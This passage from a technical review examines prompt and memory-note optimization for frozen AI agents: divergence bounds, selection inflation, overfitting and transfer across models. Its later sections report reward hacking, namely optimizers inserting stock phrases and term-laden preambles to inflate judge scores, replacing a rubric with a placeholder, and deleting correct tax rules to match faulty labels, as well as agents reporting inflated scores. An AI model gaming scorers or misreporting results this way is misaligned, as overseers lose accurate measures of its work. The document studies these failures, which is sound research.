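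where α and β are constants that depend on the scorer (this β is unrelated to the price in GRPO). The reward peaks at d = α/2β. The curve for reinforcement learning had a different shape, and training used up far more divergence than selection for the same improvement. The paper therefore warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods, and adds that a tiny, well-aimed change can matter a great deal within a small KL budget.

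The useful amount of optimization depends on the scorer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and varied the number of human-style comparisons used to train the scorer. In the paper's theory, the best KL budget is roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats. Freezing the agent's weights does not tie the size of a change to the scorer's quality.

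*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) explains the decline as a winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, when a program chooses the top-scoring answer from a larger set, the scorer is more likely to have overrated that answer.

The true reward doesn't have to fall, though. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four courses it can take as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start. The course depends on how true quality changes as one moves up the scorer's ranking. If the top-ranked answers are the best, adding candidates keeps helping, even if every score is too high by the same amount. If quality improves along most of the ranking but drops at the top, adding candidates helps at first and then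 does harm.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used a scorer that agreed with the true reward except near the top, where it gave higher scores to worse answers. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, always picking the highest-scoring one became a poor policy. With about 50 candidates or more, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer earned about 10% more true reward. They needed some true scores to tune that rule, which a loop with a single flawed scorer doesn't have.

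### What distance can and cannot guarantee

Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* puts weights, selection and text into one framework. Each is a way of changing an agent's policy, or output probabilities. The proxy gap of a policy is its proxy score minus its true performance:

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

Let d be the KL divergence of a policy π from the starting policy π₀, averaged over tasks. (This d is the divergence itself and not its square root.) Suppose also that the scorer's error on any single output always lies within a range of width M. If true quality and scores both run from 0 to 1, and the scorer sometimes overrates but never underrates, then M is at most 1. Under this assumption,

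|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(d/2)

The proof uses the fact that moving probability from some outputs to others can change the average error by at most M times the probability moved. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability moved is at most √(d/2).

If new notes move an agent by 0.02 nats and M is 1, the proxy gap can grow by at most 0.1, which is a useful guarantee. At 2 nats the formula allows growth of 1, the most that M permits, so for larger moves the bound adds no further limit. This includes the line with the stock phrase, which moved the agent by 3.8 nats.

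The formula applies equally to weights, selection and text, as long as someone keeps d small. It gives only an upper bound on harm, so a method allowed a larger d may have a higher bound and still do less harm, as Wahi shows with a small counterexample.

Imagine an agent with three possible outputs, all worthless and all equally likely. The scorer correctly gives the first and third a score of 0, but it gives the second a score of 1. The agent starts with a proxy gap of 1/3. Now compare two methods, each of which can either leave the agent alone or make one change:

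- Method A can change the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. This is a move of 0.280 nats, away from the overrated output. The largest gap available to Method A is still 1/3, from leaving the agent alone.
- Method B can change them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. This is a move of only 0.013 nats, but toward the overrated output. The gap rises to 0.40.

Method A goes about 20 times as far, and Method B is more exploitable.

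Wahi's second proposition is that if one class of policies contains another, the larger class has a worst-case proxy gap at least as large as the smaller one's. This is because the worst policy in the smaller class is also in the larger one.

This supports a better argument for frozen models than the KL analogy. If retraining could reproduce every behavior that a page of notes can produce, the worst possible exploit through weights would be at least as bad as the worst through text. Nobody has established that retraining can do this for real models and training methods. Even if it can, the argument covers only the worst exploits that exist. Comparing the exploits a search will find with a given budget requires measurements.

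### Two flaws and five outputs

Wahi also works through a slightly larger case, in which an agent has five possible outputs and one of two flawed scorers rates them. Scorer A overrates two bad outputs that the agent rarely produces. Scorer B overrates a worthless output that makes up half of what the agent writes.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
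| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Three procedures then raise the score. Selection is ordinary best-of-n. The stand-in for weight training multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Larger values of λ, up to a maximum of 20, mean stronger optimization.

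The stand-in for text is much more restricted. It multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(t × f), where f has the fixed values −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for outputs a to e, and t must lie between −2 and 2. It can therefore push the agent toward the a end of the list or toward the e end, up to a limit, but it can't pick out a single output. Wahi's numbers give these average true rewards:

| Procedure | True reward with Scorer A | True reward with Scorer B |
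|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Text stand-in, at its limit | 0.603 | 0.042 |
| Best of 8 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Weight stand-in, λ = 20 | 0.398 | 0.095 |

With Scorer A, the restriction on text seems to protect against exploitation. Pushing toward the e end makes the good output c much more common, and the limit on t stops the process before d and e become dominant. The proxy score reaches 0.792, and most of the improvement is real. Selection does slightly better with 8 candidates, but with 4,096 it returns e almost every time.

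With Scorer B, the same restriction does not help. The text stand-in pushes toward output a, and the proxy score rises from 0.751 to 0.870 while the true reward falls almost to zero. At these settings, the text stand-in does worse than the weight stand-in.

The difference comes from how common the overrated outputs are. The distance from the agent's starting behavior to producing one output every time is the negative logarithm of that output's starting probability, which is 5.3 nats for output e and 0.7 for output a. A limit on distance therefore helps prevent the agent from exploiting flaws in how rare outputs are scored, but does little to prevent it from exploiting flaws in how common ones are scored. The text stand-in moves the agent 1.22 nats with Scorer A and 0.44 nats with Scorer B, so a limit of 0.5 nats would forbid the helpful change under Scorer A and allow the harmful one under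 Scorer B.

The square-root bound holds in both cases, but it is a poor guide to which is worse. It allows the proxy gap to grow by up to 0.78 with Scorer A and 0.44 with Scorer B, while the gap actually grows by 0.20 with A and 0.39 with B.

This is a constructed model, not an experiment on language models. Wahi chose the numbers to make the point and doesn't suggest that real notes tilt probabilities in this way. The protection against Scorer A is also fragile within the model. If t could go up to 4 instead of 2, the true reward would fall from 0.603 to about 0.40. More importantly, real notes are not confined to one direction. A sentence can be an explicit request for a specific rare output, like the line with the stock phrase, and the text stand-in has no equivalent.

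### Limits on words and limits on behavior

Training-Free GRPO limits each lesson to 32 words, and some other systems cap the number of edits per round. These limits restrict how much the notes can contain, but they don't directly restrict how much the agent's behavior can change.

The length of a model's instructions is a poor guide to their effect. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), repeating the instructions word for word increased the average input from 228 to 452 tokens, but raised the score on a test of tool use over several turns only from 22.9 to 23.6. Adding two new instructions instead increased the input to only 302 tokens and raised the score to 36.0.

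The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the damage it does. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports on 67 changes to one agent's tools, ranging from a reworded description to the alteration of a whole tool. Larger changes did not cause larger losses, and the smallest kind of change, replacing a description, did the most damage. The results come from a single model and 25 tasks, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

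Some kinds of text also affect behavior that scorers tend to misjudge, such as reply length. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), average reply length ranged from about 9 to 261 words across 13 agents, almost entirely because of changes to a text file describing the agent's personality. If a scorer overrates long answers, adding a sentence that asks for thoroughness may be enough to exploit it.

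Wahi notes that when edits are capped, one edit can still replace a large block of text, and that a limit per round doesn't prevent many small edits from adding up. A short line can also hold a memorized answer, as the line about clause 14 of the Harlow contract does. Text budgets are still worth having, because they leave less room for copied answers and make each change easier for a person to review. They mainly help against overfitting to cases, since an exploit of the scorer may need only one general sentence.

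Limiting how much new notes change an agent's behavior requires measuring the change. One way is to run the agent with the new notes on separate tasks, then calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same outputs with the old notes. The average difference between the outputs' log probabilities with the new and old notes is an estimate of d. But model providers don't always reveal these probabilities, and the estimates can be noisy for long outputs.

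A method can also include a KL constraint while leaving the weights frozen. In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) store an agent's past attempts and use them to estimate which actions tend to lead to higher reward. The program then uses these estimates to adjust the model's output probabilities directly, rather than turning them into written advice. They prove that this adjustment exactly solves the problem of maximizing reward under a KL constraint. The method's stability comes from this explicit constraint on the outputs, which frozen weights and a library of written lessons do not provide.

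## Do the notes overfit the cases they were tuned on?

Even with a scorer that never errs, useless notes can look good if the program tries many versions on a small number of cases. To isolate this overfitting, we can assume for now that the contract company's judge is always right and ask only how well the notes will work on new contracts.

### How picking a winner inflates its score

In a hypothetical case, the agent would pass 60% of contracts in the long run with any of 15 versions of the notes. The program tries each version on 20 contracts and keeps the one with the best score. The average score is 12 passes, but it varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 contracts, or 11 percentage points. The highest of 15 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to pass about 79% of contracts (60 + 1.74 × 11). On new contracts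 it will pass 60%, like the others.

This effect is called selection inflation. A person who read the winning notes would find nothing wrong with them. With 200 contracts, the standard deviation is only 3.5 points, and the winner appears to pass about 66%. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

The example assumes that each version has its own independent luck. Real versions pass and fail many of the same cases, which makes the inflation smaller. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, allow for this by looking at the difference between each version's score and the original's, case by case. If no version is truly better than the original, the best one will still appear to gain roughly

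(σ_Δ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ_Δ is the standard deviation of those differences, n is the number of cases and k is the number of versions. They offer this only as an order-of-magnitude guide. It runs high when k is small: for 15 versions, √(2 ln k) is 2.3 rather than 1.74.

Overfitting gets worse when an optimizer reuses one validation set. It usually builds each version on an earlier winner and tests it on the same cases, so lucky gains can accumulate. Suppose every proposed edit is useless on average but shifts the score on this validation set by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. Choosing the best of 15 edits produces a false gain of about 9 points. If the optimizer instead tries the edits one at a time and keeps each one that raises the score, the false gain grows by an average of 2 points per round and reaches about 30 after 15 rounds.

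That calculation assumes that the effects of the edits add up exactly, which the effects of real edits won't. But it explains why fresh cases help. If the program drew new contracts for every round, the gains that earlier edits made by luck would disappear at the next test, because those edits have no effect on average.

GEPA has some protection against overfitting the validation set, because few versions reach it. In the GEPA run by Lumer and colleagues, only seven did, including the original. But GEPA uses the validation scores to choose which versions to build on, so gains from luck can still accumulate.

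### What a generalization bound can guarantee

Learning theory has a standard way to limit how far a score on tuning cases can exceed the long-run score, whatever method the program used to choose the notes. Start with one version of the notes, fixed in advance. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average score on n random cases exceeds its long-run average by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). To cover a whole collection of possible notes, multiply this probability by the number of notes in the collection. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L different notes of L tokens. Setting V^L × exp(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound:

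Ĵₙ(p) − Ĵ(p) ≤ √[(L ln V + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- Ĵₙ(p) is the average score of notes p on the n tuning cases, and Ĵ(p) is the average over all the cases the agent might meet. Both run from 0 to 1.
- L is the length of the notes in tokens.
- V is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary.
- n is the number of tuning cases.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

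For a note of only 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 100 cases and a δ of 5%, L ln V is about 576 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. The square root of 579/200 is 1.70, so the bound allows the score on the tuning cases to exceed the long-run score by up to 170 percentage points. The bound is vacuous because no gap can be larger than 100 points. Lowering it to 10 points would take about 29,000 cases.

The bound is this loose because it covers every string of 50 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish that no optimizer would write. A better version divides δ among the possible notes in proportion to P(p), the probability that a language model that has never seen the tuning cases assigns to note p. The formula then uses −ln P(p), the note's description length in nats, in place of L ln V, so the bound is looser for more surprising notes.

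If fluent advice takes about 2 nats per token to encode, a 50-token note takes 100 nats instead of 576. The bound then falls to 72 points with 100 cases and 23 points with 1,000. Neither figure is vacuous, but both are far too loose to establish whether a 5-point gain is real.

Penalizing description length also discourages notes that memorize details of the tuning cases. The rule about California contracts takes few bits to encode, because a model with some legal knowledge would assign it high probability. The line about Harlow Logistics takes many bits for its length, because nobody could guess the company's name and the clause number without having seen the contract. The stock phrase also takes few bits, but the bound doesn't help there because it doesn't limit the scorer's own errors.

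Another option is to count only the versions the program tested. With 15 versions, ln 15 replaces L ln V, and the bound for 100 cases is 17 points. This is valid only if all 15 versions existed before anyone looked at their validation scores, but these optimizers write new versions after seeing the scores of earlier ones.

A loose bound neither shows nor rules out overfitting. Only scores on new cases can show whether the notes overfit.

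### Gains on tuning cases and gains on new ones

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and another optimizer, SkillOpt, on two open-weight models. SkillOpt makes a few limited edits at a time to a document of advice and keeps them only if the score on a selection set goes up. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. To see how large a gain luck could produce, they took the real case-by-case score differences, shifted them to average zero, flipped their signs at random, and recorded the best of k simulated versions. They did this 20,000 times for each run. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points. The GEPA rows use a score that combines accuracy with correct formatting and successful completion, and the SkillOpt rows use accuracy alone.

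| Optimizer and task | Cases used for choosing | Versions tested | Apparent gain | Typical gain from luck | Gain that luck exceeds 5% of the time | Gain on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

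Two of the runs had the same reported gain of 6.0 points on MATH-500. The gain from testing 20 versions on 50 problems almost disappeared on new problems, while most of the gain from testing 3 versions on 100 problems remained.

Selection inflation can't explain all of the 6.2-point loss on HotpotQA, because a useless edit should bring the score back to where it started, not below. The edit was harmful because it added an instruction to include attached qualifiers and phrases in answers. This made the answers longer, and the scorer compares them word by word with a short reference. The selection test was too noisy to distinguish the edit from an improvement.

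With Qwen3.8-27B, the second model, GEPA's gain on mathematics again carried over to new problems. Accuracy on the 250 new problems rose from 82.8% to 90.4%, with 22 problems solved only under the new prompt and 3 only under the old one. On HotpotQA, GEPA found nothing better than the original one-line prompt and returned it unchanged. SkillOpt reported a gain of 15.6 points on HotpotQA but lost 3.2 points on new questions.

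A gain of 15.6 points on 100 cases is probably too large to be due to chance. The score during tuning started at 62.0, while the plain baseline scored 82.2 on the test questions, even though the tuning and test questions came from the same shuffled pool. The program may have presented the questions differently during tuning, in which case the edit fixed a problem that didn't exist in the final test.

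Lumer and colleagues repeated their GEPA run on the research agent with two more random seeds. These runs gained 0.290 and 0.147 on the validation tasks, and 0.130 and 0.112 on 500 new tasks. As in the first run, the agent improved on new tasks, but by less than on the validation tasks. The gap between the two gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three runs, and such wide variation would be odd if memorized answers caused the gap.

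The validation tasks shared no topics with the training questions in the first run's answer key. Yet the share of memorized text and the validation score rose together during that run, with a correlation of 0.83, because the same series of edits added both general rules and memorized facts. When Lumer and colleagues removed the memorized material, the prompt kept 0.047 of its 0.083 gain on 100 new tasks. The lost 0.036 was small enough to be noise.

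GEPA's standard instructions help explain how the answer key got there. They tell the rewriting model to identify all "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task and put it in the prompt, since the agent may not have access to it later. That description covers the answer to a single training question as well as facts about how a company's contracts work.

Agrawal and colleagues used much larger sets in their own experiments, with 300 validation cases and about 300 test cases for three of the six tasks. They report that scores drop less from validation to test with GEPA's prompts than with those of an earlier optimizer that fills prompts with worked examples. They suggest this is because newer models follow instructions and reflect on their own work better. Gains like the one from 38% to 69% on HotpotQA, with GPT-4.1 Mini, are far too large to be selection inflation on 300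 cases.

The results on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, are less reassuring. The training and validation cases came from one collection of constraints, while the test used 58 new ones. With Qwen3 8B, the version of GEPA that merges prompts scored 28.2% on the test, compared with 36.9% for the original prompt. GEPA chose the merged prompt over the original, so the merged prompt must have done at least as well on the 300 validation cases. Adding more validation cases from the same collection would not have caught this problem, because they would not have included the new constraints.

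Small acceptance sets cause problems even in careful studies. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve prompts for an LLM judge that checks AI-written clinical notes for missing facts. They measured how often the judge scored a note with a missing fact below its complete version, so random guessing would score 50%. GEPA learned from 45 consultations and used another 20 as the acceptance set, to decide which prompts to keep. A further 47 were held out until the end.

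One optimized prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations but lost 2.3 on the 47 held-out ones, with a 95% interval from −7.4 to +2.7. A second passed a decision rule that Fox and colleagues had set in advance, then gained only 0.4 points on the 47, where a single run carries about 6 points of noise. The 5.2-point gain was suspect from the start because it rested on 8 wins against 3 losses, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 23% of the time. An ordinary significance test would have shown this without using up any held-out cases. The drop can be much larger in production. Wahi describes a judge whose agreement fell from 80% on its tuning subset to 51.9% on the full suite.

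ACE doesn't choose among versions by score, but its playbook can still overfit the training cases. Ye and colleagues ran it on 200 training examples from FiNER, a task of labeling figures in financial documents. Accuracy reached 94% on the training examples and 70% to 71% on 100 new ones. The accuracy on new examples was still well above the 58% the model scored with no playbook.

The benefit came early, though. After one pass through the training examples, the playbook had about 12,000 tokens and the agent scored 71% on new cases. By the end of training, it had grown to 79,000 tokens and the score was 70%. The agent has to read the additional 67,000 or so tokens before every task, with no visible benefit on new cases.

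### Poor results that are not overfitting

Notes can also do badly on new cases because the search never found anything good. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, started GEPA from a defective prompt on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their own optimizer, VISTA, separates guessing what is wrong with a prompt from rewriting it, and sometimes restarts from a random point. It reached 87.57% from the same defective prompt.

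Good prompts therefore existed, but GEPA's search didn't find them. This is a different problem from overfitting. More validation cases would reduce overfitting but would not help a search that keeps revising the wrong part of the prompt.

The ten-point fall is a little harder to classify than the failure to reach 87%. If GEPA selected prompts in its usual way, the final prompt must have scored at least as well as the original on the validation cases, so selection noise may also have contributed to the fall.

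In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) treat overfitting and getting stuck in a local optimum as two of several problems that come with any step-by-step optimization from limited evidence. A search is stuck when every small change makes the score worse, even though a very different text would do better. They also describe a playbook that swings back and forth because the program rewrites it after each unusual failure, and a fix for a rare case that overwrites a strategy that had been working.

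They borrowed remedies from weight training, such as learning from several tasks at once and retrying tasks the agent had failed. These improved on strong baselines in three benchmarks, though the most important remedy varied by task. They describe the likeness to weight training as functional rather than mathematical, because a model's written diagnosis can be vague or wrong in ways that a gradient can't.

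In the clinical study, a search also found a method that generalizes, but the scores it used could not show this. An earlier GEPA run by Fox and colleagues had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The prompt scored 54.6% on the held-out consultations under the search's settings, which left the judge no room to reason before answering. With room to reason, the same prompt scored 66.9%.

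Sometimes agents may learn little from one task that applies to the next. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) had agents meet each task only once and collect lessons as they went. AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated phone apps, suits this approach because its tasks are related and use the same apps repeatedly. On Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tasks, agents with ACE-style notes did not consistently outperform agents that took no notes.

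Hu also tried giving the optimizer its own memory so it could get better at writing notes. With a smaller model, this produced a much larger playbook and worse results. That fits the finding on FiNER that a longer playbook isn't necessarily better.

Defects in the Toolathlon benchmark may explain why the notes failed to help there, though the thesis doesn't establish the cause. An agent that looks for its own mistake in a failure it didn't cause will write down a lesson that is no use on the next task. Hu audited 74 tasks that agents often failed and found problems with the benchmark in all of them, though in 35 the agent had made mistakes too. These were the most frequently failed tasks, so the audit doesn't show how common such defects are overall.

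### Moving notes to a different model

A company that has tuned its notes on one model will eventually replace that model. Notes that correct the old model's habits may then stop working, even on familiar cases, though notes that describe the task should still work.

Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to optimize prompts with Qwen3 8B, then ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over six tasks rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts that GEPA tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself reached 65.2%, so the prompts from Qwen3 8B achieved about three quarters of that gain.

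About half of the gain from the borrowed prompts came from HotpotQA, where the prompts explain what the second search is for. On the two mathematics tasks, AIME and LiveBench-Math, the borrowed prompts gained 3.3 and 1.1 points, compared with 10.0 and 5.9 for prompts tuned on the model itself. The borrowed prompts may have helped less with mathematics because any model can use a description of how the search works, whereas the usefulness of advice on solving mathematics problems depends more on which mistakes the model tends to make.

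Ye and colleagues moved notes in the other direction, from a strong model to weaker ones. They built ACE playbooks with DeepSeek-V3.1 and gave them to three smaller models. Each cell in the table shows the score without the playbook, then with it.

| Model reading the playbook | Labeling financial figures (%) | Diagnosing from symptoms (%) | Predicting criminal charges (F1, from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
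| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.0 → 71.0 | 63.7 → 79.2 | 0.36 → 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.0 → 71.0 | 65.1 → 68.4 | 0.24 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 → 63.0 | 65.6 → 72.2 | 0.27 → 0.32 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.0 → 64.0 | 51.9 → 51.4 | 0.01 → 0.00 |

Gemma's jump from 17% to 64% on financial labels is hard to explain unless the playbook contains real knowledge about the labels. On criminal charges, however, a playbook that nearly doubled DeepSeek's score lowered Llama's. Ye and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble with very long texts, and that ACE's lessons, which come from individual attempts, may fit the errors of the model that made them. Their own system's contexts were shorter than ACE's on at least the financial task, beat ACE's in all nine transfers, and never lowered a model's score below what it got without notes. These results are consistent with either explanation.

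If notes tuned with one model also help a different model, that is good evidence that they don't just compensate for the first model's quirks. It is weaker evidence that they don't overfit the cases they were tuned on, because any model that can read the notes can use an answer memorized in them.

### Do training-free methods avoid overfitting?

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* makes the strongest claim for leaving a model's weights alone, saying that this "avoids the common issue of overfitting." It argues that training the weights on a few dozen examples tends to make the model good at only a narrow range of tasks, whereas a frozen model keeps its general abilities and needs only a few hints.

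The paper has some good evidence that its lessons generalize. The agent's scores on both AIME exams rose with each of the three learning steps. They also rose without the Python tool, from 68.6% to 72.6% on the 2024 exam and from 52.9% to 54.0% on the 2025 exam. On WebWalkerQA, a web search test, 100 practice questions raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's score from 63.2% to 67.8%.

The method's design also limits overfitting. The program never picks the best-scoring library out of several, so selection can't inflate the library's score as it does in GEPA. And with only three updates, the lessons have little chance to become specific to particular problems.

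A gain on new problems doesn't rule out overfitting. To check for it, we would need to compare the gain on the practice problems with the gain on new problems of the same kind. ACE on FiNER, for example, has a sizable gain on new cases but also a gap of more than 20 points between training and test accuracy. Lessons about competition-style mathematics should also transfer fairly easily to AIME, and each exam has only 30 questions, however many times the agent attempts them.

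In one result, on a subset of WebWalkerQA, the lessons lowered the single-attempt score of QwQ-32B, a smaller model, from 27.5% to 25.5%. This is a weak counterexample, because the percentages match a subset of 51 questions, where two points is one question, and the score for getting at least one of three attempts right rose by the same amount.

Methods that leave the model's weights frozen can still overfit. The model can't store the tuning cases in its parameters, but the notes can contain them, as the answer key in Lumer and colleagues' prompt did. Selection inflation doesn't depend on weights either, since it affects any choice of the best-looking option from a noisy comparison. Vassilyev and colleagues are right that these problems come from the optimization process rather than from what it changes.

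Optimized text often does help on new cases, sometimes by a lot, and it can do so after tuning on a hundred examples or fewer. But the tuning score is not a reliable measure of how much it helps. A gain that luck could easily produce, given the number of versions and cases, deserves no confidence. A larger gain is more credible but still needs a test on frozen held-out cases, since SkillOpt's apparent gain of 15.6 points turned out to be a loss.

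## Do the notes learn to exploit a flawed scorer?

Testing on held-out contracts can't reveal an exploit like the stock phrase, because the phrase works on new contracts as well as old ones. Detecting such an exploit requires a repaired scorer, a different scorer, or human grading. Researchers have tried all three on scorers with flaws that nobody planted for an experiment.

### Early work on in-context reward hacking

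In 2024, researchers began to use the term "in-context reward hacking" for when a model exploits a scorer without any change to its weights. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. The score was incomplete because it measured engagement but not toxicity.

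In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) looked instead for errors in the main score. They had GPT-3.5 improve 23 college application essays, with the model acting as both judge and author. The judge marked each essay against a rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. After five rounds the judge's marks were well above those of human readers using the same rubric, and the human marks fell in the last round. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human marks rose in the later rounds.

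The GPT-3.5 judge gave marks that were too high only when it had also read the earlier exchange. A copy that saw each essay on its own gave marks close to the human ones, so the essays had not acquired a feature that would inflate the judge's marks regardless of context. The gap between the judge's marks and the human ones was no longer significant when judge and author saw different numbers of earlier drafts. The stock phrase in the contract example, by contrast, works on a judge that has seen no earlier exchange.

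Each of these loops also improved a single piece of writing and left no notes for the next task. They show that a score can drift away from quality while the weights stay fixed, but not that a memory text can carry an exploit from one task to another. The underlying weakness persists in newer models, which often follow incorrect test results when they revise code (*COBALT*, 2026).

### Incidents in production

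Wahi's report from September 2026 describes loops that did write lasting instructions, for agents doing commercial work. It covers ten test suites, which use three kinds of scoring:

- Seven compliance suites have 9 to 19 cases each. The agent decides whether a contract clause breaks a policy, quotes the offending words and explains why. Code compares the decision with a human reviewer's. It accepts the quotation if the words shared with the reviewer's passage make up at least half of all the words in either. An LLM judge decides whether the explanation matches the reviewer's.
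- Two suites of freer contract work have 47 and 100 cases. An LLM judge decides whether the agent's output satisfies a written statement of what it should contain.
- One suite has 54 code repositories. An LLM judge rates each from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and the loop rewrites the judge's own instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings.

The clearest exploit was in the explanations the agent wrote for compliance work. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms, and the optimizer changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

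That comparison doesn't show whether the explanations improved, because finding defects and explaining them are different skills. Wahi also describes the judge failing a sound explanation that lacked a standard phrase. The agent had objected to a revenue target because the contractor couldn't control it, while the reviewer had objected that the target belonged in another type of contract. If many of the failed explanations were like this one, the original 23.1% was too low, and part of the rise corrected unfair marks. To measure how much, people would have to mark the explanations from before and after the change.

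The figures are probably based on few cases, too. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of cases in any of the seven compliance suites, so both seem to come from subsets of the cases (3 out of 13, for example, would give 23.1%).

The second incident happened in an early prototype of the loop that tunes the code judge. One rewrite replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program couldn't parse, and the program silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, so the loop promoted the rewrite. A person caught the mistake in an audit.

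Rating every repository 3 can produce a smaller average error than using a real judge if the judge is too generous. Suppose the reference ratings for four repositories are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge is off by 1.25 points on average, while a constant 3 is off by only 0.5, although it can't tell the repositories apart. The program calculated the error correctly, and the improvement might well have held up on new repositories, but a small average error was only a proxy for the ability to distinguish good code from bad.

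In the third incident, the labels were wrong. The program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the comment, even if the comment described a violation. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge marked it wrong because the agreement was labeled compliant. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. A new judge would not have caught the error, because it would have relied on the same label.

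Wahi also classifies as reward hacking the judge prompt that agreed with 80% of the reference ratings on its tuning subset and 51.9% on the full suite. A drop on new cases suggests overfitting instead, though even that is uncertain because the reference ratings came from two sources. Senior engineers rated 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated to their ratings labeled the other 39. If the tuning subset was those same 15 repositories, the judge agreed with 12 of the 15 human ratings but only 16 of the 39 model ratings, and the change in the source of the ratings could explain part of the drop.

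Agents that had access to stored answers also reported inflated scores.

Other flaws in these suites penalized good work. One judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in a clause where it had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term. The word-overlap test rejected correct quotations that left out boilerplate. Optimizing against such scores may lead the agent to flag semicolons and copy boilerplate.

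Telling the code judge to be stricter did not fix its leniency. It had rated a service that leaked memory until it crashed 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert rated it 1. The judge exactly matched the reference ratings on 25 repositories at the start, and on 23 to 25 over four rounds of rewriting the rubric. Making it write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, raised this to 28. Wahi treats this as the one change that worked, but a gain of three repositories over the start is small for a single run.

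The whole report needs similar caution, because it has one author and outsiders can't reproduce its results on the company's internal systems. All the agents and judges come from one model family, the pass rates are from single runs, and most suites have fewer than 20 cases. Wahi recorded failures as they came up in other work, so the list is weak evidence of how common they are. One run on the 100-case suite had no failures that the company's later guardrails could detect. Its pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The similar gains are good evidence against overfitting, but they don't rule out an exploit, because the same judge marked both sets.

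### Repairing the scorer

Public benchmarks give a better idea of how often published gains depend on natural flaws. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined large gains from GEPA, SkillOpt-Lite (a simplified relative of SkillOpt) and similar optimizers on twelve benchmarks. They read the optimized texts, picked the one rule most likely to explain each gain, and added only that rule to the original prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

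However, a short rule can raise the score without exploiting a flaw in the scorer. On PUPA, the privacy benchmark, a rule against copying personal details into outside requests recovered roughly the whole gain, but protecting those details is what the task requires. Repairing the scorers is a stronger test. Zeng and colleagues found flaws in eight of the twelve benchmarks, fixed them and rescored the same prompts. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

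The table gives four examples for GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each cell shows the score before and after optimization. GEPA produced the prompts for AIME and HotpotQA, and SkillOpt-Lite produced the one for LiveMathematicianBench, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics.

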